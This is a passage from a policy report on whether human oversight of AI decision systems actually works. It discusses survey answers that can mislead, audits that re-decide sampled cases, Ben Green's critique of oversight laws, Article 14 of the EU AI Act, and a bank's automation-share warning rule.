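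These figures show who formally makes the decision, but not how long people spend on recommendations or how often they catch a wrong one. The manager in the ICO's example who rejects a job applicant with one click would also count as a person making a decision with AI support.

The result on exit plans is more troubling because firms described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace. They were also answering their own supervisors, so they had little reason to understate their preparations. An exit plan covers moving away from a supplier, which may take months, so a firm with a good plan might still be unable to get through a week's outage. But if most firms have not tested a planned exit, it seems unlikely that many have tested the sudden loss of a supplier.

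No official survey appears to have established how many organisations have a tested fallback, a named person who can stop an AI system, or reviewers with enough time. Answers to such a survey could easily mislead. For example, a claims office with one reviewer for 480 claims a day could report that it has human review, although the reviewer would have only one minute per claim in an eight-hour day.

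| Survey question | Office's answer | More revealing question | Office's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have a fallback if the AI is unavailable? | Yes, our reviewer would decide claims by hand | What share of a normal day's claims could staff decide by hand? | About 3% |
| Does a person review the AI's decisions? | Yes, all of them | How long does the reviewer have for each? | One minute, without breaks |
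| Is a named person responsible for the AI? | Yes, the head of claims | Who could stop it at 7 am on a Sunday? | Nobody |

All the answers in the second column are true, and an organisation could give them without meaning to mislead anyone. If a survey asked for the date and result of the last exercise, an organisation that had never held one would find it harder to give a favourable answer.

### Audits that look at practice

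An auditor can check whether an organisation does what its policies require. The FCA did something close to this in 2026 when it published observations from its testing with firms. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that many firms were still investing too little in governance. Some had added controls only after they started using the AI, and others had not adapted their monitoring when the system changed.

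That second weakness hurt the claims office, where an overnight update introduced the fault. A monitor the office had set up for the old version might not cover the new version's mistakes. The FCA also expects firms to have fallback options and to know whether they rely on a single model. Its observations are useful examples, but they do not show what proportion of firms have each problem.

In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written before the EU postponed the relevant duties, a practitioner who helps organisations prepare for the Act describes similar weaknesses that come up repeatedly. One is the belief that compliance is the vendor's job, when organisations also need their own evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system, and of how staff raise problems. The account is based on one adviser's work, so it cannot show how common these gaps are elsewhere.

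Public bodies have investigated individual systems more closely, though not always successfully. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that Robodebt complied with the law, after a senior official had misled him. Auditors who rely on an organisation's description of its process can be misled in the same way. It would be harder to mislead an auditor who took a random sample of closed cases and had independent experts decide them again.

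Nobody seems to have published an audit of this kind covering many organisations. It would be expensive, since experts would need access to confidential files and time to study them. However, an expert could check 50 household claims in 25 hours, at 30 minutes each, so a regulator could cover 20 insurers in 500 hours. It would learn more about whether review catches errors than it could from the insurers' written policies.

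### Can a duty of oversight do harm?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He says these laws assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests that people often cannot. An agency that expects a human to catch errors may then adopt a system it would otherwise have considered too unreliable. When the system causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who failed to override it.

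Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and approve or reject it.

Some of the cases fit his argument well. Cigna's denials looked like medical judgements because its doctors signed them. Poland's job advisers had the right to override the algorithm but little time or encouragement to use it.

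Other evidence is less favourable to Green. Allegheny County's call workers noticed many children whose scores were too low, and the social workers in Grimon and Mills' trial probably did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone. A rule that assumed oversight never works would have lost these benefits. Green's proposal allows oversight, but only with proof in advance that it works. Such proof can be hard to get, and in Allegheny County it came from an accidental fault.

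Defenders of a legal duty of oversight can reply that it is a necessary minimum. The AI Act requires human oversight in addition to a good system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data governance, accuracy and robustness. The oversight requirement, Article 14, is meant particularly for the risks that remain after a supplier has met these. Without a duty of oversight, an organisation could dismiss its reviewers as soon as the AI seemed reliable, and would then have nobody to notice a fault or take over the work.

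In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, propose that organisations calculate how much of a process they have automated, weighting each task by the time it takes. A warning appears if the share reaches 80%, unless the law requires a person to take part in at least one of the tasks. The researchers regard that person as a "defensible recovery point".

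In their example, a bank divides a loan application into five tasks. If it automates all five, the automated share is 100% and the warning appears. If a person supervises the underwriting, the share falls to 80%, which is still high enough for a warning, but none appears because the law requires her supervision. If the bank had employed her voluntarily, the warning would have appeared. The rule ignores whether she catches any errors, so it creates the kind of false assurance that worries Green.

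Elsewhere in their method, the researchers consider whether a role has a manual fallback and how much downtime the organisation can tolerate. They also acknowledge that formal oversight does not guarantee real control. But they have applied the method only to simplified examples, so nobody knows whether it would lead organisations to keep the right people.

A legislature could combine the two positions by requiring a reviewer from the start and, within perhaps a year, evidence that the review works. Testing reviewers on past cases with known answers might provide that evidence without putting any claimant or child at risk. It is harder to decide whether an organisation may use the system during that year. Green's approach would keep the system out of use until the evidence exists, while the minimum-duty approach would allow it with a reviewer whose effectiveness nobody has tested. Waiting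 seems better when wrong decisions are hard to reverse, as in Michigan, where some people lost their homes. The case for waiting is weaker when an AI suggests which small claims to pay, since a mistake usually costs the insurer a little money.

The UK's financial rules partly address Green's concern about blame, because the FCA expects senior managers to be personally accountable for their firms' AI systems. If a claims handler misses a wrong refusal because she has one minute per file, the manager who chose the staffing level also has to explain it, since that manager could have known that one minute was too little.
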